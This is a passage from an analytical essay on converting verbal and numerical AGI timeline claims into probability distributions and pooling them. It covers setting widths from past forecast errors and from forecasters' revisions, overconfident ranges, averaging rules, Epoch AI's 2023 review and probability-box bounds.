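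Suppose nine old forecasts have ratios of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.7, 2.2 and 3.0. With nine values, the lowest, middle and highest are reasonable estimates of the three percentiles. Multiplying a five-year forecast by these ratios gives a range of 3 to 15 years with a median of 6. The median is later than the original forecast because these forecasters tended to be too early.

There is good evidence that setting the width from past forecast errors works for energy. Kaack, Apt and colleagues tested this in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (2017), using the US government's Annual Energy Outlook, whose past projections had sometimes missed by several hundred percent. A bell curve based on past errors described the uncertainty comparatively well, and better than the Outlook's own alternative scenarios. But the Outlook forecasts the same quantities every year,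 so a record of its errors builds up quickly. AGI forecasters have no such record, so anyone converting their dates into distributions has to use forecasts of other technologies.

Old technology forecasts, like AGI claims, have to be coded before their errors can be measured. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins, 2013) graded how much interpretation each forecast needed to yield something measurable. Forecasts from government documents needed the most. The forecasts were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it, and those with shorter horizons were more accurate. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. For AGI, the balance between early and late errors would support keeping the speaker's date in the middle of the distribution.

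Kott and Perconti, in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), judged 1990s forecasts about military technology in 2020 and found them quite accurate. This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but it doesn't tell us how wide to make the distribution around a date, because scoring a forecast as right or wrong about 2020 doesn't measure how many years early or late the technology was.

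It is doubtful that any of these forecasts is a fair comparison for AGI. Many predicted improvements to things that already existed, and the forecasters could describe the result precisely, but neither is true of AGI. However, Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, although they could not determine why from their data.

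Past forecasts of AGI itself would be a closer match, but their errors can't be fully measured until AGI arrives. In 1965, the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By the end of 2026 the wait had reached 61 years, so the ratio of actual to predicted wait is at least 3 and still rising. Every AGI forecast whose date has passed likewise gives only a minimum ratio, and forecasts that may still prove too late have no ratio at all. Dropping the unfinished cases would leave no data, and treating today as the arrival date would make the errors look smaller than they are.

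The closest thing to a recent error record is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which compared the *AI 2027* scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. It found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate everything takes about 1.5 times as long (1/0.65), which moves the scenario's takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The 65% is an average by category, and counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%.

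A single scenario can't supply an interval, because its predictions tend to be too fast or too slow together. It is also a poor guide to the direction of the next error. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI was speeding up its own development by an amount that *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Someone who had learned in February to lengthen this team's timelines by half would have corrected in the wrong direction, at least on that measure.

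### What revisions reveal

A speaker who has changed their forecast several times has given some evidence about its width. Suppose that someone's average arrival date is 2036, and that the results of a large experiment next year will move it to 2033 or 2039 with equal probability. They can't sincerely give a range of 2035 to 2037 today, because they already know that they will soon believe one of two dates outside it. For a consistent forecaster,

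Var(T) = average of Var(T given the new evidence) + Var(the revised mean)

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The second term is 3², or 9. If the forecaster will still have a standard deviation of four years after the experiment, today's variance is 16 + 9 = 25, for a standard deviation of five years. The expected revision therefore sets a minimum width. Revisions whose direction the forecaster can predict are a different matter, since someone who expects to move three years later should do so now.

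The formula needs a finite mean, so it fails if "never" has any probability. A version for probabilities avoids this. Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, which implies that

chance of later reaching at least x ≤ p / x

where p is today's probability of arrival by some date. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a 4% chance can expect to raise it to 50% or more with a probability of at most 8%. If such jumps happen often, the original 4% was too low.

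Two forecasters' histories show how far medians can move. The table uses AI Futures Project's record, and a bare year again means the middle of that year. The April 2026 entries subtract the shift of about 1.5 years given in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070, inferred from 30% by 2040 | Unknown |
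| Early 2020 | 2050, inferred from 40% by 2040 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060, for transformative AI |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 or January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In November 2020, between the second and third rows, Kokotajlo gave even odds that "the point of no return" would come by 2030. AI Futures Project records this as an AGI median of 2030, though a point of no return could come before or after AGI. Some of the twenty-year drop that year may therefore reflect a change in which event was being forecast.

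Lifland's July 2022 forecast shows how a wide distribution can accommodate a large later revision. His median was about 2050, but he also gave about a 20% chance by 2036 and mentioned a "fat right tail". By April 2025 his median was 2031, so his probability for 2036 had passed 50%. By the formula, a consistent forecaster who starts at 20% has at most a 40% chance of later reaching 50%. If he had given the same median but only a 1% chance by 2036, the limit would have been 2%. A converter who knew only the 2050 median could easily have drawn that narrower distribution.

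A rough minimum for the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared later changes in the median, treating the median as the mean. This gives 2.4 years for Kokotajlo's changes from January 2025 to April 2026, and 5.4 years for Lifland's from January 2024 to April 2026, including some moves between the rows of the table. On a bell curve, multiplying the standard deviation by 2.56 gives the width of the middle 80%.

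| | Kokotajlo, January 2025 | Lifland, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the median | 2.5 years | 14.5 years |
| Minimum 80% range from later revisions | 6 years | 14 years |
| 80% range borrowed from the tasks question | 5.6 years | 33 years |
| 80% range borrowed from the occupations question | 2.1 years | 12 years |

The occupations width is too narrow for Lifland and much too narrow for Kokotajlo. The tasks width is easily wide enough for Lifland but slightly too narrow for Kokotajlo. These minimums leave out whatever was still uncertain in April 2026, so the true ranges should be wider. But five changes for Kokotajlo and seven for Lifland are small samples, and an unlucky run of news could make a reasonable range look too narrow.

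Forecasts also sometimes change without new evidence. If the yearly chance of AGI is constant, the median moves one year later for every year that AGI does not arrive, which may partly explain Kokotajlo's move from 2027 to 2030 during 2025. Lifland no longer remembers exactly why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, but thinks that spending time around people with shorter timelines was at least part of the reason. A group's median can also stay about the same while individual members revise their forecasts. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that the overall results in 2019 were consistent with those of 2016, although the people who answered both surveys had moved to later dates.

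### The 2026 revisions

During 2026, AI Futures Project increasingly forecast milestones other than AGI. Besides Automated Coder, it uses Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. AGI in its record means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder to reach than either of the other milestones.

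| Milestone and forecaster | January | April | August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | – |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | – |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | – | – | End of 2028 | 2027 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Lifland | – | – | About 2030 | 2027 |

Mixing the rows would exaggerate the revisions. Comparing Kokotajlo's AGI median of December 2030 with his Automated Coder median of November 2027 suggests a shift of three years between January and August, but the shift for Automated Coder alone was about two years. The team's forecasts have also assumed no deliberate slowdowns since August, whereas before then the team had not been clear about whether they allowed for any.

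The November revision followed a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. All the forecasters on the team now expect Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give AGI a 35–65% chance before 2028. Lifland's earlier figure of about 2030 comes from a post of his quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

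Lifland's August range was wide enough to allow a move of about three years in less than three months, so the move need not be a sign of overconfidence. A lognormal through his 10th percentile and median for Automated Coder gives about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, and an automated researcher could hardly arrive before an automated coder. A forecast that starts at 20% should rise to 50% at most 40% of the time. If his range had the same median but the proportions of the occupations question, the starting chance would have been about 2%, and it should rise to 50% at most about 4% of the time.

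The team's model did worse on a more specific quantity. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high in November. This is evidence that the model's range was too narrow, though even with a good model, outcomes given a 4% chance will occur in about one of every 25 such tests. The 1.7 is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3, in which case there may be little discrepancy to explain. Halstead and Lifland had both moved their forecasts later to allow for unknown errors, but that wouldn't have helped much in either case, since the surprise was on the early side.

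The revision argument also depends on people taking in evidence as it arrives. The blogger thezvi thinks many of those who changed their minds in November should have done so months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that a document published with one of Anthropic's models six weeks before the METR report already gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. If thezvi is right, the jump partly reflects a delay in updating, and a converter who attributes it to new information will make the earlier distribution too wide.

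### Are people's own ranges too narrow?

There is strong evidence that people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, so widths borrowed from those ranges tend to be too narrow as well. *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain* (Teigen and Jørgensen, 2005) reports five experiments in which people gave ranges for general-knowledge quantities. When asked how sure they were of ranges that were supposed to be 90% certain, people could answer 50% or less, and the ranges contained the truth even less often. The width also hardly changed when the instructions asked for a higher or lower level of confidence. Many participants seem to have given a range that felt informative, whatever confidence level they were asked for.

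A "90%" range that deserves only 50% confidence has to become about 2.4 times as wide, because on a bell curve a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations each way and a 50% range extends 0.67. Suppose a speaker says they are 90% sure that AGI is between 3 and 12 years away, with a median of 6. Each end is a factor of 2 from the median. Widening the range 2.4 times on a logarithmic scale turns that factor into about 5.4, so the corrected range runs from about 1 to 33 years.

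That is probably too strong a correction to apply automatically. The experiments were about facts that participants could have looked up, and AGI forecasters who publish percentiles have usually thought about them for longer. Their record can't settle the matter yet either. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median 10% date of 2022, and the combined forecast in AI Impacts' 2016 survey reached 10% in 2025. Both years passed without such a system, but that should happen nine times in ten when a 10% forecast is well calibrated.

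### Reproducing a belief or correcting it

Whether to widen a range depends on what the distribution is for. A distribution used to compare speakers, or to score them later, needs to reproduce what each speaker believes, including any overconfidence. If a converter widens a narrow forecast and AGI arrives outside the original range, the speaker gets credit for doubt they never expressed. A distribution meant to give the best estimate of when AGI will arrive should correct for known errors, but it is then the converter's forecast, with the speaker's date as one input.

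A bare date has no stated range to reproduce, so it is easy to confuse what the speaker believes with a correction to that belief. A width borrowed from other forecasters is a guess at the speaker's belief, while a width taken from past errors is a correction, which can describe the speaker's reliability without describing what they think. A width based on the speaker's revisions falls between the two, because it shows how wide their range should have been if they were consistent. The practical solution is to record the speaker's date, the guessed belief and any correction in separate columns, and to note the source of each width.

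For claim B, the borrowed widths put the 10th percentile between late 2027 and late 2029. The tasks question gives spring 2028, which is defensible because it agrees with the other half of the survey and roughly passes the revision check. The 90th percentile could be anywhere from early 2034 to about 2091, so a converter who uses 2039 should label it as their own assumption.

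## What happens when converted claims are pooled?

A histogram of AGI dates shows how far people disagree but leaves out how unsure each of them is, so it is a mistake to read the tallest bars as the most likely years of arrival.

A histogram of the dates people give matches their pooled forecast only if everyone is certain of their date. Suppose two people hold the same lognormal forecast for AGI, with a median at the end of 2036 and a spread of 0.8. Both give a 10% chance by August 2030 and a 90% chance by November 2054. A histogram of their medians has a single bar at 2036, which suggests certainty, but averaging their forecasts gives the same curve they started with, with an 80% range of 24 years.

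The forecasts published by Samotsvety (2023), a team chosen for its record on Metaculus and in forecasting contests, can be misread in the same way. Its table gives an "80% CI" of 2030 to 2053 for the year in which AGI becomes 50% likely. This interval describes the spread of the members' medians, not an 80% chance that AGI arrives between those years. On average, the members gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, which implies only a 32% chance that it arrives between those two dates.

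### Getting the claims ready

A pool needs one claim per person, usually the latest. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports three estimates that Hassabis gave within a year. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 that it might come around 2030 or sooner, and by October that it could come in 2028 or 2029. A dataset containing all three would count him three times, twice for views he had since revised. Hassabis also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so even his latest date may be partly advocacy.

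Pooled claims also have to be about the same event. Samotsvety's members forecast when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly capable human with access to experts. In such a test, the judges try to tell the AI from the person. A commenter on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* objected that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy. An AI could also pass the test without changing the economy much, perhaps because it cost too much to run. Since passing the test and transforming the economy can each happen without the other, forecasts of them shouldn't be pooled.

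Finally, old claims need updating for the time that has passed. If AGI has not arrived by date s, the speaker's probability for every date up to s has to go, and the rest has to be scaled up until it adds to 100% again:

F(t | not by s) = (F(t) − F(s)) / (1 − F(s))

The numerator is the probability the speaker gave to arrival between s and t. The denominator is the probability they gave to arrival after s or never.

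The lognormal that Legg described at the end of 2011 has a median of December 2026. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the update goes as follows.

1. The curve reaches 50.5% by the end of 2026, which leaves 49.5% for later dates.
2. The new median is the date by which half of that remainder is used up, where the original curve reaches 50.5 + 24.75 = 75.25%.
3. The original curve reaches 75.25% after 19.2 years, in the spring of 2031.

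The median therefore moves from about 2027 to about 2031, and the 90th percentile from January 2036 to mid-2039. Someone who pooled the old curve without updating it would put Legg's probability of AGI by the end of 2030 at 74% instead of 48%.

The updated median depends heavily on the width of the original curve. A lognormal through the 10% and 50% dates from Legg's 2011 interview, 2018 and 2028, has a median only about a year later than the other curve's. After the same update, its median is early 2037, six years later than the other curve's, because a wider curve has more of its remaining probability in the distant future.

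The probability of "never" grows in the same way. The example forecaster in the first section gives "never" 20% and reaches a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. If 2040 ends without AGI, the chance of "never" becomes 20/50, or 40%. The formula fails for anyone who was certain of AGI by a date that has passed. A person coded as 100% sure of AGI by 2020 has no probability left to scale up, so the converter would have to invent a new forecast for them.

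The update also ignores everything a forecaster would have learned since 2011 except that AGI has not arrived. The Decoder reports that Legg's newer median for "minimal AGI" is 2028, three years earlier than the mechanically updated median, though the two events may not be identical. Where a speaker has made a newer claim, it is better than an updated old one.

Some people now say that AGI, or even superintelligence, has already arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said, "I do think we're there." Neither named a definition or a test. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports that in November, Elon Musk said superintelligence had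 arrived, citing an announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician had produced with an AI model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that AI still could not drive a car as well as a teenager can after 20 hours of practice.

If Huang and Brockman are right that AGI as Legg meant it has already arrived, his forecast should be scored rather than updated, and it did very well. A converter who is unsure whether it has arrived can weight the two cases by their probabilities. With a 10% chance that AGI is already here, Legg's updated 48% by the end of 2030 becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.48, or 53%.

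### Pooling the five invented claims

The five invented claims all date from December 2026 and concern the same event, so they need no updating. The simplest pool is the average of the five probabilities at each date:

F_pool(t) = [F_A(t) + F_B(t) + F_C(t) + F_D(t) + F_E(t)] / 5

D's own figures give 10% by the end of 2030. The other four need a curve, and here each gets a lognormal with a spread of 0.8. The end of 2030 is four years away, so a speaker with a median of m years has

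F(4 years) = Φ(ln(4/m) / 0.8)

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. If A's "a few years" is a median of three years, ln(4/3)/0.8 is 0.36 and Φ(0.36) is 64%. A bare year means the middle of that year.

The table pools the claims twice, with different readings of A, C and E.

| Claim | First reading | By end of 2030 | Second reading | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "AGI within a few years." | Median in 3 years | 64.0% | Median in 5 years | 39.0% |
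| B: "My median is 2032." | Median in 5.5 years | 34.5% | The same | 34.5% |
| C: "It could arrive as early as 2028." | Median in 1.5 years | 89.0% | 10th percentile in 1.5 years | 47.8% |
| D: 10%, 50% and 90% dates | As stated | 10.0% | The same | 10.0% |
| E: "I don't expect it before 2040." | Median in 13.5 years | 6.4% | 25% by the end of 2040 | 1.3% |
| Average | | 40.8% | | 26.5% |

In the second reading, C's 10th percentile of 1.5 years implies a median of 1.5 × exp(1.28 × 0.8), or 4.2 years. E's 25% within 14 years implies a median of 24 years.

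Pooling the same five sentences gives about 41% under the first set of readings and about 27% under the second, and the pooled median moves from mid-2032 to autumn 2034. C is the weakest of the five claims, but its coding accounts for 8.2 of the 14.3 points between the two results. A accounts for 5.0 and E for 1.0. The evidence on "could" favours the second reading of C, and changing C alone would lower the first pool to about 33%.

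The two results fall to 38% and 23% if a bare year means the end of the year instead of the middle, so they are not bounds either.

### Other ways to average

Taking a simple average amounts to assuming that one of the five people is right but nobody knows which. Another common rule is the geometric mean of odds. It turns each probability into odds, multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability. A third rule takes the median probability.

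| Rule | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 41% | 27% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 36% | 18% |
| Median probability | 35% | 35% |

The median is the same under both readings only because B is the middle claim each time and its coding did not change. The median of the other four claims is 37% under the first reading and 24.5% under the second.

The geometric mean of odds is far more sensitive than the simple average to very low and very high probabilities. Adamczewski illustrates this with two pairs of forecasts. For 1% and 10%, the simple average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the simple average falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who said 0.1% meant it. With converted claims, however, the extreme value often comes from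 the converter's curve. The 1.3% in the example came from reading "I don't expect it" as 25% and then choosing a spread of 0.8, not from anyone's stated forecast. A different spread would have given a different extreme.

The AI Impacts survey is an extreme case of this problem. Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean of odds because, for nearly every year, some respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 100%, and one such curve determines the result. He tried replacing extreme values with milder ones, but the result depended heavily on the limit he chose. The geometric mean roughly matched the simple average only when he set the limit at odds of about 1 to 10. He finds that limit strange because the survey itself had asked people about 10% and 90% chances.

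One can also average years instead of probabilities, but a few very late answers then dominate the mean. In the survey, the median answer for when there would be a 50% chance that all occupations are automated was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years.

*Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* fits lognormals to published timelines and also gets different results depending on how it combines them. Its "aggregated" curve gives transformative AI an 8% chance by 2036, and its "mean" curve gives 19%. By 2100 the two curves are close, at 77% and 74%.

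### Epoch AI's review

In 2023, Epoch AI pooled ten published timelines for AGI or transformative AI. The forecasts are now old, but the review documents its choices well enough to show the effect of each. Epoch split the timelines into five from explicit models and five from people's overall judgement, then worked in four steps.

1. Take the pairs of dates and probabilities that each source gives.
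2. Fit a gamma curve to them, and use it to fill in the missing figures.
3. Ask eight members of staff how far they trust each source, and average their weights.
4. Combine the models with a weighted average of probabilities, and the judgements with a weighted geometric mean of odds.

Epoch used different rules for pooling models and judgements because it regarded the models as rival sets of assumptions. If exactly one set is true, multiplying each set's chance of being true by the probability of AI under it, then adding the results, gives the overall probability. The judgements already took many considerations into account, so Epoch pooled them as experts' forecasts on a single question.

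| Pool | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | 3022 |
| Five judgements | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | 2107 |

Epoch warned that its curve fitting had "an important subjective component" and would probably misrepresent some beliefs. The entry for Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, is an example. He had given transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted the curve to the last two figures and ignored the first. The fitted curve gives a 24% chance by 2030, six years before the date for which he had said "more than 10%". The two claims are logically compatible, but few people who believed 24% by 2030 would describe their view as "more than 10%" by 2036.

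The fits seem to have affected the pooled figures too. For 2030, the table lists the five models at 8, 6, 4, 1 and 3%, and their weighted average as 8%. The average could be that high only if the first model had practically all the weight, but it had half. Recalculating from the listed figures gives about 6%. Epoch most likely averaged the fitted curves, which don't necessarily pass through the listed figures.

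The weights greatly affected the pooled result for the models. Staff gave Ajeya Cotra's "bio anchors" model, which estimates the computing power AI needs by comparison with brains and evolution, from 14 to 83% of the weight. Applying each person's weights to the listed figures for 2050 gives pooled probabilities from 16 to 41%. The same calculation for the judgements gives a narrower range, 54 to 59%, because those forecasts were much closer together. Epoch says that the pooled model timelines are sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method.

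Before pooling, Epoch left out forecasts that were hard to summarise as probabilities or lacked a detailed explanation, and it names Kokotajlo's as an example. His median was among the earliest at the time, so a rule about format also removed an early date. Epoch also included Cotra in both pools, once through her model and once through her personal forecast, which relied on the same model. Staff who trusted one of these tended to trust the other.

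Samotsvety's forecasts, a single entry, have been aggregated in at least three ways. Samotsvety took simple averages of its members' answers. David Atkinson, whose calculation Epoch adopted, fitted a gamma curve to each member's forecast and combined the curves using the geometric mean of odds. The commenter on the forum post drew a straight line through the averages, with time on a logarithmic scale.

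| Calculation | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2026 | 2041 | 2164 |
| Atkinson | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2024 | 2043 | 2104 |
| Commenter | 30% | 57% | 79% | 2025 | 2042 | 2148 |

The medians agree to within two years, but the 90% dates differ by up to 60 years. Most of that gap seems to come from the gamma curves, not the rule for combining them. Samotsvety also reported the geometric mean of odds of its members' raw answers, which for 2100 was 82%, almost the same as the simple average. The gamma's short tail would explain the extra seven points in Atkinson's figure. As the commenter pointed out, nothing keeps the commenter's line between 0 and 100%. It reaches 100% in about 2222, so it gives no probability to AGI never arriving.

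### Pooling words in one's head

Most people who hear several AGI claims form an overall impression rather than calculate an average, and that impression depends on whether the claims came as words or numbers. Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022), in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, ran eight studies with 7,334 participants. People who saw two numerical forecasts of 60% tended to settle on about 60%. When two advisers both said "likely", however, people were more inclined to conclude "very likely", as if the second forecast added to the first.

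In one study, two fictional financial advisers both said that a share price was "rather likely" to rise (7 on a ten-point scale). According to Chicago Booth, the business school where Gaertig works, more than 29% of participants then chose 8, 9 or 10 for their own forecast. Among participants who saw numbers instead, a little over 10% went higher than the advisers. Most people in both groups did not go higher, but the share who did was almost three times as large with words. The effect also appeared when people bet money on a football game, and when they heard from more than two advisers.

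Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) found in *Combining verbal forecasts* that whether estimates rise or fall when a second adviser repeats a phrase depends on the phrase, not the probability it conveys. Their participants took "a chance" to mean about 42% and "not completely certain" to mean about 52%. Hearing "a chance" from a second adviser raised their estimates by 0.86 points on a ten-point scale, while hearing "not completely certain" from a second adviser lowered them by 0.52. Numerical forecasts raised estimates by less, about half a point, an effect Mislavsky and Gaertig had not consistently found.

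Three executives who each say there is "a chance" of AGI by 2030 may therefore leave an audience more confident than any of them is. If they had expressed the same view by saying that AGI by 2030 is "not certain", the audience might have ended up more doubtful than any of them.

A pooled forecast should sometimes be more confident than the forecasts that went into it. If two advisers start from even odds and each reaches 70% from separate evidence, each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. Together they multiply the odds by 5.4, which gives 84%. If both advisers used the same evidence, the answer stays at 70%. Strueder and Windschitl (2024), in *Combining Forecasts From Advisors*, tested whether people notice this difference by giving them predictions about tennis doubles matches from two scouts. Either both scouts had watched both players on a team, or each had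 watched a different player. In the first of two studies, with 241 participants, estimates moved towards certainty by 0.38 points on a nine-point scale when the evidence was separate and by 0.22 when it was shared. Estimates also moved further when the predictions were in words (0.45 points) than when they were in numbers (0.15), whether the evidence was separate or shared.

People who forecast AGI mostly watch the same models and benchmark results, and they read one another's forecasts, so a second "likely by 2030" should add little to the first. An average that makes no adjustment for independent evidence may be slightly too cautious for this group, but treating every forecast as new evidence would be a larger error.

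In the four experiments of *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers*, participants averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities significantly more accurately when they had numbers instead of words. Someone pooling verbal AGI claims should therefore convert each claim to numbers separately before combining them, and use a spreadsheet for the calculation.

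## How much of the resulting precision is false?

Pooling the five invented claims gave a 41% probability of AGI by the end of 2030 under one set of readings and 27% under another. Both numbers look like measurements, but only one of the five speakers gave a probability for that date. To find out how much of the precision the converter added, one can work out which values the claims allow before fitting a curve, then see which assumption rules out all but one of them.

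### Bounds on a distribution

Economists use this approach for surveys that some people don't answer. Suppose 80% of a sample respond and 30% of those say yes, which is 24% of the whole sample. The true share is 24% if none of the missing people would have said yes, and 44% if all of them would have. Reporting 30% means assuming that the people who didn't answer would have said yes at the same rate as those who did.

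In what Charles Manski calls partial identification, the analyst starts with the range that the data alone allow, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how far each narrows it. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), he warns that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

For a whole distribution, the range is a pair of curves that give the lowest and highest possible values of F at each date. Risk analysts call this pair a probability box. Scott Ferson and colleagues explain how to build and combine such boxes in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (2003). Claim B's limits on F, at most 50% before 2032 and at least 50% afterwards, form one such box.

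A forecast can have a wide distribution but a narrow box. D's 10th and 90th percentiles are 45 years apart, so D is very unsure when AGI will arrive. But D's box has no width at the end of 2030, because D gave the probability for that date.

### The five claims at the end of 2030

| Claim | Reading | Lowest F(2030) | Highest F(2030) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "AGI within a few years." | More likely than not within "a few" years, which means at most four | 50% | 100% |
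| B: "My median is 2032." | F reaches 50% in 2032 and can't be higher before then | 0% | 50% |
| C: "It could arrive as early as 2028." | "Could" rules out only a zero chance | 0% | 100% |
| D: "10% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075." | As stated | 10% | 10% |
| E: "I don't expect it before 2040." | Less likely than not by the end of 2039 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | | 12% | 62% |

The average can therefore be anywhere from 12% to 62%. C accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points; A, B and E account for 10 each, and D for none.

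Even this range depends on how the converter reads the words. If "a few" could mean five years, A's lowest value falls to 0% and the lowest average falls to 2%. If A is certain, A's lowest value is 100% and the lowest average is 22%. Many of Wark's intelligence analysts took "expect" to mean about 80%. On that reading, E denies only that AGI is 80% likely by the end of 2039, which raises the highest average to 68%.

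The pooled median is even less certain. If C's "as early as" rules out anything before 2028, the upper curve first passes 50% in 2028. The lower curve never gets above 38%, because C and E might both believe AGI is impossible. So the five claims allow a pooled median of 2028, any later year, or no median at all.

### What each assumption narrows

The table adds assumptions in order, and each row keeps the ones above it.

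| Added assumption | Average by the end of 2030 | Width |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the readings above | 12–62% | 50 points |
| C gives at least a 5% chance by the end of 2028 | 13–62% | 49 |
| Until 2040, the yearly chance of AGI, if it hasn't arrived yet, never falls | 14–54% | 40 |
| C's median is later than 2030 | 14–44% | 30 |
| The yearly chance is constant for A, B, C and E, and the converter picks one date for each | 31% | 0 |

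The third row works by limiting how much probability can build up early. B reaches 50% in mid-2032, after 5.5 years. If the yearly chance never falls, F after four years can be no higher than it would be with a constant chance:

F(4 years) ≤ 1 − 2^(−4/5.5) ≈ 40%

The same formula with 13 years puts E at no more than 19%. For C, a 5% chance in the first two years means at least as large a chance in the next two, so F(2030) is at least 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. The assumption has to stop at 2040 because D's figures imply that the average yearly chance falls from about 5.7% in 2031 to 2040 to about 4.5% in 2041 to 2075.

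Some of the assumptions are easier to defend than others. The 5% is cautious given the experiments on "could", and the later median for C follows from the evidence that people use "could" for the early end of their range. The assumption that the yearly chance stays steady or rises is more debatable, since someone who thinks current methods will either succeed soon or fail would reject it.

In the last row, the converter sets the medians for A, B and E at 3, 5.5 and 13.5 years and C's 10th percentile at 1.5 years. These choices remove the remaining 30 points of uncertainty, but nothing in the claims supports them over nearby values. Printing "31%" suggests an error of half a point, although the earlier assumptions allowed anything from 14 to 44%.

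With the same four dates, the lognormal curves used for the earlier pools give 33%. This is close to the 31% by luck, so it doesn't confirm that figure. Switching to the lognormal raises C from 25% to 48% and lowers E from 19% to 6%, and these changes largely cancel out in the average.

### Why a sampling interval doesn't help

Survey averages often come with a sampling interval, which shows how much the average might have differed if the researchers had drawn another sample and asked the same question. For a large sample, the usual 95% interval is

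average ± 1.96 · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people. The interval shrinks as more people answer. A misreading doesn't shrink, because the converter applies it to every copy of the same sentence.

Suppose 500 people make the five invented claims, 100 people for each. The readings that gave 41% now give an interval of about 38 to 44%, and the readings that gave 27% give about 25 to 28%. The two intervals don't overlap, although they come from the same 500 sentences, and the bounds are still 12 to 62%.

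### A share of votes described as a chance

In late 2025, a dispute over an expert survey showed that people can misunderstand a number even when the interval around it is narrow. The survey, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), was the first report from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. It presented three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves difficult research problems. In the moderate one, it is an effective collaborator. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best human minds and do years of research in months or less.

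Respondents estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as "best matching" the progress made. The institute plans to ask the panel to choose that December and compare the result with the forecasts. On average, experts expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". The median answer for "rapid" was 20%, and the middle half of answers ran from 10% to 30%.

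The original report described these shares as chances. Its summary said the average expert saw a 23% chance of the world "most closely mirroring" the rapid scenario. The report later dropped that qualification and said experts assigned the scenario a 23% chance, with a 95% interval of 22.1 to 23.7%.

That interval looks too narrow even as a sampling interval. A quarter of the experts answered 10% or less and a tenth answered 50% or more. With answers that spread out and at most 339 people, the usual formula gives a margin of at least ±1.2 points, not ±0.8. What the 23% measures is a larger problem than the width of the interval.

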